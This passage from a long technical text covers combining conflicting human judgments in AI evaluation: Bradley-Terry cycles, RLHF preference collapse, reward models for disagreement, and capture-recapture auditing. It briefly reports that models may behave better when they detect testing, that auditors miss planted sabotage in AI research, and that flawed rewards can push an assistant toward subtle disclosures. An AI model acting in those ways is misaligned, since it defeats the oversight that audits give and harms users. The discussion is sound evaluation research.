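The majorities form a cycle. Each output appears in six judgments and the raters call it worse in three, so the Bradley-Terry model gives X, Y and Z the same strength. It would also give equal strengths to three outputs that nobody could tell apart, but these raters all have firm views. They would agree completely if the developer asked about accuracy, privacy and pressure separately.

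More raters won't solve the problem. If 300 people divide equally between the three orders, every pair splits 200 to 100 and the strengths are still equal. An analyst would notice the conflict only by checking the votes against the model's predicted 150 to 150 split. *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021) uses the cycle ratio, the share of the variation in the comparisons that a set of scores can't explain. The ratio is 1 for this cycle, and would be 1/9 if majorities of the same size all fitted the order XYZ.

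If the groups are unequal, the model can produce an order that a clear majority rejects. Suppose 40 people share A's order, 35 share B's and 25 share C's. Across all the pairs, they call Y worse 110 times, X 105 times and Z 85 times. The model therefore ranks Y as the worst, even though 65 of the 100 people think X is worse than Y.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, point out that any model with one score per item forces the items into a single order. They propose treating the comparison as a game in which two players each choose an output, and the player whose output more raters prefer wins. The best strategy may be a random mix, as in rock-paper-scissors, and every output in the mix counts as a winner. X, Y and Z all win, whether the groups are equal or not. This avoids a false order, but the list of winners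 doesn't show that the raters were judging by different things.

Cycles occur in real groups. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five professional designers compared images from four AI models. No individual designer's choices contained a cycle, but the group's majority choices did for 6–15% of prompts, depending on what the designers were judging. Random rankings would produce cycles for 21% of prompts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common order rather than belonging to opposing camps. But the low rate doesn't rule out opposing camps, because if three of five designers share a ranking, every majority follows it and no cycle can occur, however strongly the other two disagree.

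### Ways to recover the conflict

A developer can change the question or the analysis. The costs below are for the nine choices that A, B and C made.

| Change | Extra cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the deciding reason | Nine short reasons, which somebody has to sort | Influences the rater doesn't notice or mention |
| Compare on one named property at a time | 27 choices for three properties | Problems nobody named, and how much each property matters |
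| Allow ties and "cannot compare" | Little per choice, but more choices to reach a clear order | Why the rater could not choose, and conflicts between raters who can |
| Fit a separate scale for each group | Roughly as many choices per group as one scale needs | Disagreement within each group |

Asking for reasons is the easiest way to discover that A, B and C are judging by different things. People often have several reasons. In *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, Lesterhuis and van Daal analysed 596 explanations of why a teacher chose one text over another and found 2,054 references to aspects of quality, more than three per decision. A form with room for only one reason per decision would lose most of these.

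Judges' reasons also help show whether they are judging what the researcher wants to measure. Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025) had three groups compare the same 25 essays by learners of English and comment on each decision. The comments suggested that the groups' scales were not equally valid. But asking for reasons may not make an automated judge more consistent. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a judge comparing how well outputs followed instructions kept its choice after their order was swapped in 70% of 30 pairs when it first recorded its view of each component, and in 77% when it didn't, a difference of only two pairs.

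Naming the property to be judged would remove the disagreement in the example, because all three raters would rank the replies in the same order on each property. The developer would still have to decide whether privacy matters more than accuracy, and nobody would have compared the replies for flattery. Real raters may also disagree about a named property. In *TASTE*, designers judged overall preference and seven specific properties, each on its own set of 80 prompts. They agreed more than they did on overall preference for only two of the seven, the accuracy of the layout and the accuracy of the requested text. They could check both against the prompt. They agreed least on colour harmony. Each extra property took a designer about three hours, at roughly $90 an hour.

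Allowing ties helps when raters have no real preference. Guerdan and colleagues warn that forced choices can distort the win rates on leaderboards that use the Bradley-Terry model, just as they distort yes-or-no ratings. Some analysts count a tie as half a win for each side, and Davidson's extension of the model estimates how likely ties are. But a tie can mean that two replies are equally bad in the same way or bad in different ways, so raters should also be able to answer "cannot compare", and the developer should report those answers separately. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) similarly classes two items as incomparable if a group's combined scores favour one and its combined rankings favour the other. Neither ties nor "cannot compare" would break the cycle here, because A, B and C each look at one property and have no trouble choosing.

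Separate scales work best when the developer has a good reason to expect groups to have different standards, such as experts and the public. Even then, the scales can rank models identically when the groups disagree about many pairs. Jha compared screened experts with ordinary crowdworkers on 2,885 pairs of replies for which each group was unanimous. The groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs but ranked the six models in the same order. This was partly luck. Jha estimates that changing the group would have a 28% chance of changing the rank of at least one model when there are six, and an 86% chance when there are ten.

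Jha's results also suggest that these disagreements reflect more than indecision about close calls. The groups' majority labels differed on about half of all the pairs, whether the two models were close in overall quality or far apart. But the two experts on a pair also disagreed with each other half the time, so a single scale for "experts" would hide a lot of disagreement too.

Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model assign each rater a reliability instead of dividing raters into groups. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several that give less weight to inconsistent raters. These versions help when raters are careless, but they don't resolve this conflict. A, B and C are equally consistent, so the model could fit one of them better only by arbitrarily treating the other two as unreliable.

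### An order without a level

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the ratios between strengths, so multiplying every strength by ten doesn't change its predictions. A set of three dangerous replies can therefore have the same strengths as a set of three harmless ones, and the best reply in a set may still be unacceptable. Comparisons would also hide differences in how strict raters are. The *DisaBench* annotators, for example, differed in strictness but ranked the categories of harm almost identically.

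One solution is to include outputs whose level is already known. Zhao and colleagues used paintings on which the experts' scores closely agreed as fixed points for the scale. Two ways of turning comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 then differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points. A developer could add a reference reply that reviewers have already judged barely acceptable and ask raters whether each new version is worse. This works only if raters compare the replies on the same property, because a reply can be more accurate than the reference reply and still disclose more about the user.

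The developer can also collect scores and comparisons together. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, annotators first scored each of two replies from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect). They could then label common kinds of failure, and finally they chose the better reply or declared a tie. This takes longer than only choosing between replies, but it can show that the preferred reply was also flawed.

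### Choosing pairs, scores or marks

Pairs are the best choice when a developer has a few versions to rank, raters differ in strictness, and everyone can judge by the same property. Ten versions make 45 possible pairs and 50 make 1,225, but a well-connected sample of pairs can be enough. Before publishing a scale, the developer should check whether the majority preferences form cycles and ask at least some raters for their reasons.

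Scores are better than pairwise comparisons when somebody has to decide whether an output is acceptable, or when there are too many outputs to compare in pairs. They are also worth collecting when style can easily sway an automated judge, as long as the scale is fine enough to avoid constant ties.

Marks are necessary when the developer needs to know what to fix, or when raters may be objecting to different things. If the budget allows, raters can mark two outputs side by side and then choose between them. The marks would show which problems A, B and C each noticed in X, Y and Z, and the choices would show which problems each rater considered worse.

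## Training reward models on contested judgments

Developers usually train reward models on raters' choices between two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Fitting the reward model reduces a disagreement among raters to a single number, and training the assistant on that number can make it almost always give the kind of reply that only a modest majority preferred.

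### How a 60–40 split becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply X because it is more accurate, and 40% prefer reply Y because it reveals less about the user. The reward model gives each reply a reward, which is the logarithm of its Bradley-Terry strength (here, how good the reply is). The gap between the two rewards predicts what share of raters will choose X:

predicted share = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

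Training looks for the gap with the lowest average loss:

loss = −0.6 × ln(predicted share) − 0.4 × ln(1 − predicted share)

The loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the actual share, 0.6. The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds of choosing X, which is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each rater contributes only one choice, so the gap would be the same whether the 40% barely minded X or thought it dangerous.

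In the second stage, the assistant earns the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting behaviour. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities. If the assistant started with even odds and now produces X with probability *p*, a weight of 0.1 gives:

value = 0.405*p* − 0.1 × [*p* ln(*p*/0.5) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.5)]

The value is highest where its slope is zero, at ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0.405/0.1 = 4.05. The odds of X are then e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant produces X about 98% of the time.

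After training, the assistant's odds are its starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power of 1 divided by the penalty weight. A weight of 1 would reproduce the 60–40 split, and a weight of 0.2 would give 88%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. The formula assumes that training reaches the best possible result, so a real assistant may stop short of 98%.

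By the same arithmetic, the assistant's choice can depend on whether one rater notices a detail. When A, B and C compared two revisions of the transcript, they voted two to one against disclosing the medical detail. The odds are 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024 to 1, so the assistant would choose the revision without the disclosure 99.9% of the time. If C had overlooked the detail, C would have had no preference and cast no vote, leaving one vote on each side and a 50% chance of either revision.

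According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training combines conflicting judgments, many developers take a majority vote among raters before training. The reward model is then trained only on which response won, not on the size of the majority. No finite gap between the two responses' scores fits that label perfectly, so training keeps widening the gap until something else in the process limits it.

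### Training as a vote

The two groups of raters in this example judged different properties, but the reward model receives no information about which property each group judged. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context. Hidden context includes anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is or, in this example, whether C noticed the medical detail.

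Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with hidden context, standard training ranks replies by Borda count, a measure taken from a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The proof uses the fact that when the Bradley-Terry model is fitted as well as possible, each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the reward, so a reply that wins more often must have a higher reward. The result assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any reward.

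Their example of this harm is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% have high incomes and 20% have low incomes, and the two groups value three replies as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reply | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Borda count |
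|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 7 | 1 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| List of deadlines | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Explanation of grants | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.2 |

The essay tips rank first, although they are nearly useless to the low-income students, and the explanation of grants ranks last despite having the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from choices alone, because choices don't show how much people care. They warn that giving more weight to intense preferences would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme views.

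Borda count also explains how the Bradley-Terry model can go against a clear majority, as it did in the earlier example with 100 raters. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins by 7 points to 6 over blue, although three of the five people put blue first. The result is also easy to manipulate. If blue's three supporters pretended to like red least, red would fall to 4 points and blue would win. Blue would also win, by 11 points to 9, if everyone voted honestly but the options included a second, almost identical shade of blue that everyone ranked just below the first. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies a particular problem for language models, which often produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings.

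A real reward model may not even follow Borda count, because it has to score millions of replies using features they share. The survey describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the lower-ranked one.

### What split preferences are about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of such disagreements on general requests in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets previously released only with merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each reply in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. Leaving aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs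 and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the split pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
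| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference rather than annotator mistakes. The table supports this only in part, because they inferred the causes without asking the annotators. An annotator who overlooked a false claim in a long reply could look like one who prefers detail. The figures also show that much of the disagreement is about style, so a developer who protects every minority view equally will spend as much effort on disagreements about headings as on those about privacy.

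Standard reward models barely distinguished pairs of replies that split annotators from pairs on which they agreed. One model was trained on merged HelpSteer2 labels to predict annotators' scores. Its scores for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better reply, 0.86 when most called it a tie, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every annotator's label shrank these gaps but did not help the models tell split pairs from agreed ones.

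*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that training hate-speech classifiers on majority labels made them overconfident about posts that divided annotators. It suggests that reward models may have the same fault, but only as a hypothesis, since it tested one dataset and one family of models. With three annotators per post, it also couldn't distinguish a real difference in standards from one person misreading the post.

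### Dropping or down-weighting contested pairs

The simplest response is to leave contested pairs out, as the original release of HelpSteer2 did with samples on which annotators disagreed strongly. This stops the reward model from learning a 60–40 split as a preference for X. But the model still has to score X and Y, which it will do by generalising from pairs on which raters agreed. If those pairs are mostly about accuracy, the model will still score X higher, even though nobody has considered the privacy objection.

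*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for particular countries. It gives a choice less weight the more strongly a global reward model favours the reply that the country's annotators rejected, on the grounds that a very unusual choice is more likely to be a mistake. That may be true of careless annotators, but someone who notices a harm that everyone else missed also makes an unusual choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) keeps the judgments but lowers the reward where annotators disagree. This makes the trained system more cautious in disputed cases without deciding who is right.

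### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a spread of rewards for each reply. One version of their model predicts an average and a variance, and calculates the share of raters who prefer reply X to reply Y like this:

predicted share = Φ[(average X − average Y) / √(variance X + variance Y)]

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result to a share between 0 and 1. The other version divides the reward scale into steps and predicts a probability for each, so it can represent two opposing camps as two peaks.

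They tested both on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward models received no information about which criterion a rater had used. The researchers then measured how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round an assistant's safeguards.

| Training data and model | Preferred the harmful reply | Chose the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts |
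|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices, standard model | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices, standard model | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, stepped distribution, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, stepped distribution, using a pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the reward at the bottom 1% of the distribution. Using it roughly halved the standard model's preference for harmful replies and slightly reduced helpfulness. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since the version that used the average did worse than the standard model.

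The distributions also showed that something was missing from the data. In the version with an average and a variance, the replies explained 89% of the variation in rewards for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This is a fairly easy case because the raters were following two sets of written instructions, whereas differences in what individual raters notice are likely to be less clear-cut.

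Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that choices alone cannot determine the variance either. A 60–40 split fits an average gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, but it also fits a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. Fang and colleagues solve this by also asking raters whether each reply passes a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of raters put a reply above the low bar and 16% put it above the high bar, its average is 0.5 and its spread is about 0.5. If the shares for another reply are 60% and 40%, its average is still 0.5 but its spread is about 2, so raters disagree far more about it.

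A small reward model trained on MultiPref, with labels for the two bars from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose the better reply in 80.4% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 71.7% for a standard model. On another benchmark it did slightly worse (58.2% against 59.3%). The extra labels came from models, not from the raters, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger model's judgment, and the study doesn't show that the predicted spread matches how people disagree.

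Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the response pairs that strongly divided annotators, and standard models did slightly worse than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method scored 0.55 and 0.57, while Zhang and colleagues' best model, which predicted the spread of HelpSteer2 scores, reached 0.65. A score of 0.65 may be enough to choose pairs for people to review, but not to decide automatically which disagreements matter. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its predicted distributions more often had several peaks when human ratings were polarised.

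### Separate rewards for groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains separate reward models for groups of raters who disagree. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stabilize. It trains the assistant with a maximin rule, which at each step raises the reward of whichever group is worst off.

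They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different preferences, and first trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of 10 to 1, the model was wrong more often than right about the minority. A developer who tested it on the same mixture of raters would have seen about 69% overall accuracy, as good as the balanced model's.

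The maximin assistant beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. The assistant given standard training on the 10-to-1 mixture won 55.1% and 45.1%. The raters were simulated, GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the test used only 50 prompts. The algorithm assigned every simulated rater to the correct group, but real raters may not divide so clearly into two groups. A, B and C, for instance, agree about the medical detail but disagree about the tone.

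Maximin also requires comparing one group's rewards with another's, but rewards inferred from choices have no natural zero. If each side in the 60–40 example gets a reward of 1 from the reply it prefers and 0 from the other, maximin produces X and Y equally often. Adding 1 to every reward in the minority's model changes none of its predictions, but the minority then never appears worse off than the majority, so maximin produces X every time. The developer therefore has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, perhaps by using a reply that both groups judge barely acceptable as a shared reference point.

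*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no groups or rater IDs. It learns a set of reward models that reproduces the split among raters. If 60% of raters prefer response X to response Y, six out of ten models would score X higher. Each model can be used to train a different version of the assistant. This preserves the split, but somebody still has to decide which version a user gets.

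### Personalised rewards

A developer can also learn a reward for each user. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that training a separate model for everyone would take too much data, so most methods describe each person by a few numbers in a shared model and estimate these from a handful of choices. This suits disagreements about length, format and technical level, which mainly affect the person reading the reply. It is less suitable for disagreements about disclosures that harm a third party. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

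People whose preferences are hard to predict may get worse results. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that developers can save money by having a model simulate people's choices, but that the simulations are less accurate for some people than for others. Their method asks real people the questions expected to help most, taking into account how well the data already represent each person.

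Even without personalisation, it helps to collect more than one choice from each rater. With one choice per person, indifferent raters produce the same 50–50 split as two equal and strongly opposed camps. Showing raters some pairs more than once can help distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences.

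### Rewards for marked passages

All these methods start from judgments of whole replies. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) attached rewards to passages instead. Workers read answers to factual questions, marked irrelevant or repetitive text and factual errors, and noted missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of problem and chose how much weight to give each model.

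Marking each type of error separately suits raters who look at different things, because they don't have to combine objections about accuracy and privacy into a single vote. The assistant trained this way made fewer errors of both marked types than one trained on overall preferences. Workers preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases, preferred the other assistant's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. Marking errors took about as long as comparing answers, at six minutes a question. The models were small and the tasks fairly factual, so harms that people dispute would be a harder test.

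The method has a serious weakness when raters mark freely. In Wu and colleagues' design, a sentence is labeled "has error" if a factual-error mark overlaps it, and generally "no error" otherwise. During training, the reward is +1 for each sentence the reward model classifies as "no error" and −1 for each it classifies as "has error".

Suppose a developer used this design for harms and gave each transcript to one rater. If A read the transcript, the sentence disclosing the medical detail would get the label "no error", even though A objected to it in the second round. More data would not necessarily help. Suppose every rater would object to a subtle disclosure, but each notices it only 40% of the time:

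| Sentence | Raters who would object if shown it | Labels saying "has error" | Most likely label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious disclosure | 100% | 90% | Has error | −1 |
| Subtle disclosure | 100% | 40% | No error | +1 |
| Harmless sentence | 0% | 0% | No error | +1 |

When the developer treats raters' silence as approval, a subtle disclosure gets the same reward as a harmless sentence, even though everyone would object to it if they noticed it. This also gives the assistant an incentive to replace obvious disclosures with subtle ones.

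Wu and colleagues avoided a similar mistake in one part of their data. They had told workers not to check irrelevant passages for factual errors, so they excluded sentences marked only as irrelevant from the factual model's training. A developer can treat unmarked sentences similarly, counting one as acceptable only if a rater has considered the concern and rejected it. That requires at least some second-round answers. Using the predicted probability of an error instead of a fixed +1 or −1 would also help, because the subtle disclosure would then receive a lower reward than the harmless sentence.

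### Comparing the responses

| Response | What happens to the 60–40 split | Extra data | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop or down-weight contested pairs | It has less influence, or none | Several judgments per pair, or a general reward model for comparison | Little evidence that it protects minority views |
| Predict a distribution | The model can treat X and Y as divisive | Several judgments per pair, and preferably ratings against two bars | Fewer harmful choices with a pessimistic score, but weak detection of split pairs |
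| Group rewards with maximin | Each side has its own reward, and the worse-off side has priority | Rater IDs, several choices per rater and a common scale | Good results with simulated groups |
| Personalised rewards | Different users can get X or Y | Choices from each user | Promising for matters of taste, with a risk of reinforcing users' views |
| Rewards for marked passages | Accuracy and privacy get separate rewards | Marks, and answers about unmarked passages | Better factual answers from small models |

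For concerns like those in the transcript, passage-level rewards with second-round answers are the best starting point, because they keep the reasons for an objection. A distribution is more useful when the developer has only overall ratings. Group rewards make sense when there is independent evidence that the groups exist.

### One assistant has to do something

Supporters of standard training can object that an assistant still has to choose. It either discloses the medical detail or doesn't, and disclosing it half the time still harms people. Users also need consistent behavior so they know what to expect. Zhang and colleagues note that even developers who care about disagreement may want a fixed policy, such as refusing whenever any user thinks the model should.

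The objection is right that some aggregation is unavoidable for shared behaviour. It doesn't follow that Borda count, or whatever the training software happens to produce, is the right way to do it. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, offers many other rules, and they give very different results for the same 60–40 split:

| Rule | How often the assistant produces X |
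|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100% |
| Standard training with a penalty weight of 0.1 | 98% |
| Match the raters' split | 60% |
| Maximin, if each side has the same amount at stake | 50% |
| Maximise average benefit | 0% if the minority has more than 1.5 times as much at stake per person, and 100% if it has less |

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared standard training with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to win a majority vote against any rival. They measured how far the average benefit to users could fall short of the best possible under each method. When users reliably choose what benefits them more, Nash learning's worst case is at most about half as bad as standard training's. No method that uses one choice per user can do better in the worst case. But with only two replies and no penalty, Nash learning follows the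 majority, so it would not help the 40% here.

Halpern and colleagues argue that choosing a rule means making a value judgment, and that developers should make it explicitly. This answers the objection convincingly, although it doesn't settle who should choose. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues showing that who the raters are and how developers handle their disagreements can change how a trained model behaves. The paper also warns that methods designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

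Some disagreements need no such rule. After the second round, only the flattery and the tone still divided A, B and C.

### Checks before training

A developer can run most of these checks on data it already has:

1. Count the pairs on which raters split, then read a sample of 50 to 100 with the raters' reasons. Deal with oversights and unclear instructions before choosing a method for differences in values.
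2. Check what the training data record when a rater says nothing. If silence counts as approval, show raters a sample of unmarked passages and measure how often they object.
3. Keep rater IDs, collect at least two choices from each rater, and repeat some pairs.
4. Compare the reward model's average gap on split pairs with its gaps on agreed preferences and agreed ties. If the split pairs look like agreed preferences, the model has not learned that people disagree.
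5. Report accuracy separately for each group of raters, since an overall figure can hide a model that is usually wrong about a minority.
6. Calculate what the planned penalty weight would do to a 60–40 split, and compare this with what the trained assistant does on a few contested prompts.
7. Write down the rule for combining judgments and who chose it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends stating how the model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success. The developer should answer both questions before seeing which rule favours its preferred model.

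## Auditing a model when auditors flag different behaviours

After training an assistant, a developer has to find out what it learned, including behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Auditors search for such behaviour without a list of what to look for, and two auditors of the same model can report very different findings. Usability researchers have been measuring a similar problem since the 1990s. They call it the evaluator effect, meaning that people who evaluate the same product by the same method report different problems.

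### How little evaluators overlap

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse video recordings of the same four test sessions. Together the evaluators found 93 problems, of which only 20% were found by all four and 46% were found by only one. Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe problems from the full set. No problem appeared on all four lists. Eleven appeared on more than one, but four of those had originally been found by only one or two evaluators. The evaluators' findings did overlap more for severe problems than for minor ones. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), by the same researchers, reports that 41% of the severe problems were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one.

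Later work found the effect in experienced evaluators too. *The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of eleven studies, reports that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen repeated the test with 19 professionals in *What you get is what you see* (2014). On average, each of the nine who watched moderated sessions reported 33% of the problems that those nine found together.

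MeasuringU collected 33 results and found a median agreement between evaluators of 27%. The median was 59% where evaluators had watched the same users. The lowest result came from four teams that evaluated a calendar program, each largely in its own way. Together they found 162 problems, only one of which appeared in all four reports.

The difference between 27% and 59% matters for AI audits because auditors of a model seldom see the same evidence. Each usually writes their own prompts, and the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Their lists are therefore more likely to resemble the four teams' lists than the lists of people who watched the same set of videos.

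The percentages from usability testing don't apply to model audits. Unlike a calendar program, a model may be able to tell when somebody is testing it, and may behave better as a result. Also, overlooking one of 93 usability problems usually does little harm, whereas a single dangerous behaviour can be the whole reason for an audit.

The causes and the remedy probably carry over to auditing. *The evaluator effect* blames vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem, and an instruction such as "look for concerning behaviour" is vague in all three ways. It recommends using several evaluators. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors scored 21.9% on average at identifying planted flaws in AI research. Pooling two audits raised this to 33.9% and pooling all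 of them raised it to 47.0%, but about half the flaws were missed by all the auditors.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between auditors' lists to estimate how many concerns a model has in total. Ecologists use it to count animals, and in 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues applied it to software reviews, treating the defects each inspector found as one capture.

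Suppose one auditor reports 20 concerns, another reports 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The first auditor found 6 of the second auditor's 15, or 40%. If the first auditor finds 40% of concerns in general, the 20 on the first list are 40% of a total of 50. Chapman's formula adjusts this calculation for small numbers:

estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) / (shared + 1) − 1

The estimated total number of concerns is 21 × 16 / 7 − 1, or 47. The auditors found 29 different concerns between them, so about 18 remain to be found. The estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 20 concerns.

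It also depends on the matching rule. Suppose a more lenient rule pairs four more of the auditors' findings.

| | Strict matching | Lenient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concerns | 6 | 10 |
| Different concerns found | 29 | 25 |
| Estimated total | 47 | 30 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 18 | 5 |
| Rough 95% range for the total | 29–67 | 25–36 |

The auditors appear to have missed more than a third of the concerns under the strict rule but about one in six under the lenient rule, although they did the same work.

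False alarms distort the estimate too. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked proof, works out the simplest case, in which one list is complete and correct and a quarter of the items on the other are false. The estimated total is then a third too high, because the false items can't match anything on the first list and make it look as if the first auditor missed a lot.

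The method can work when two searches are very different. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) planted faults in 140 items of scientific data. A checking program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 of the faulty items, and a language model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so both flagged 45. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 132 faulty items from these counts, close to the true 140. The case was favourable because each item was either flagged or not, so nobody had to decide whether two descriptions matched.

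### Four assumptions behind the estimate

The first assumption is that the searches are independent, meaning that whether one auditor finds a concern doesn't change the chance that the other will. Auditors with the same habits violate this assumption. In a separate test on code, Dong had a language model read programs with hidden defects, and a single reading caught 10.7% of them. Eight readings would have caught about 60% if they had been independent and every defect had been equally likely to be caught. They actually caught 30.0%, because they kept finding the same defects. When auditors overlap for this reason, capture-recapture underestimates what they missed. When auditors divide the work, they overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

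*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine shared blind spots. The chance that every auditor on a panel misses a fault stops falling after three or four auditors, at 9.0% when the auditors' models are least independent of the audited model and 0.5% when they are most independent. Shared evidence has a similar effect. An auditor who reads only the provider's logs catches most faults recorded there but misses all others.

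The same paper shows that two auditors' results reveal little about what a larger panel would find. Two sets of assumptions fit the same results for one and two reviewers, but nine reviewers together would still miss 0.94% of faults under one set and 4.64% under the other.

The second assumption is that all concerns are equally easy to notice. Suppose a model has 20 obvious concerns, which each auditor notices 80% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, which each notices 10% of the time. Each auditor would find about 20 concerns, and about 13 would be on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 30, when the true number is 60. The auditors would believe that together they had found nearly 90% of the concerns when they had found fewer than half.

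The third is that the analyst can match findings exactly, which the table shows is important. The fourth is that the auditors agree on what counts as a concern. An auditor who sees nothing wrong with flattery will never report it, however carefully they search, but the formula counts it as something they missed.

Raters A and C show how much this can matter. They each marked two concerns in the transcript, with none in common, so the formula gives a total of eight. After the second round, they both endorsed only two of those four concerns, the invented statistic and the medical detail. Using only those two, the formula gives three. Four marks are far too few for a real estimate, but auditors with longer lists can take the same precaution of counting only concerns that both endorse.

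### An estimate that failed without warning

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, November 2026) reports tests of capture-recapture on the actions that AI agents take, such as changing a record or sending an email. Several logs, each incomplete, recorded these actions, and the aim was to estimate the total number. This should be easier than counting concerns, because everyone can agree on what an action is.

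In four studies, Theodoro took complete logs, deleted entries in various ways, and checked how often the estimate's 95% interval contained the true number. The last column of the table suggests a similar problem in an audit.

| What happened to the logs | Intervals containing the true number | Comparable problem in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Entries lost one at a time, with exact matching | 95% | None |
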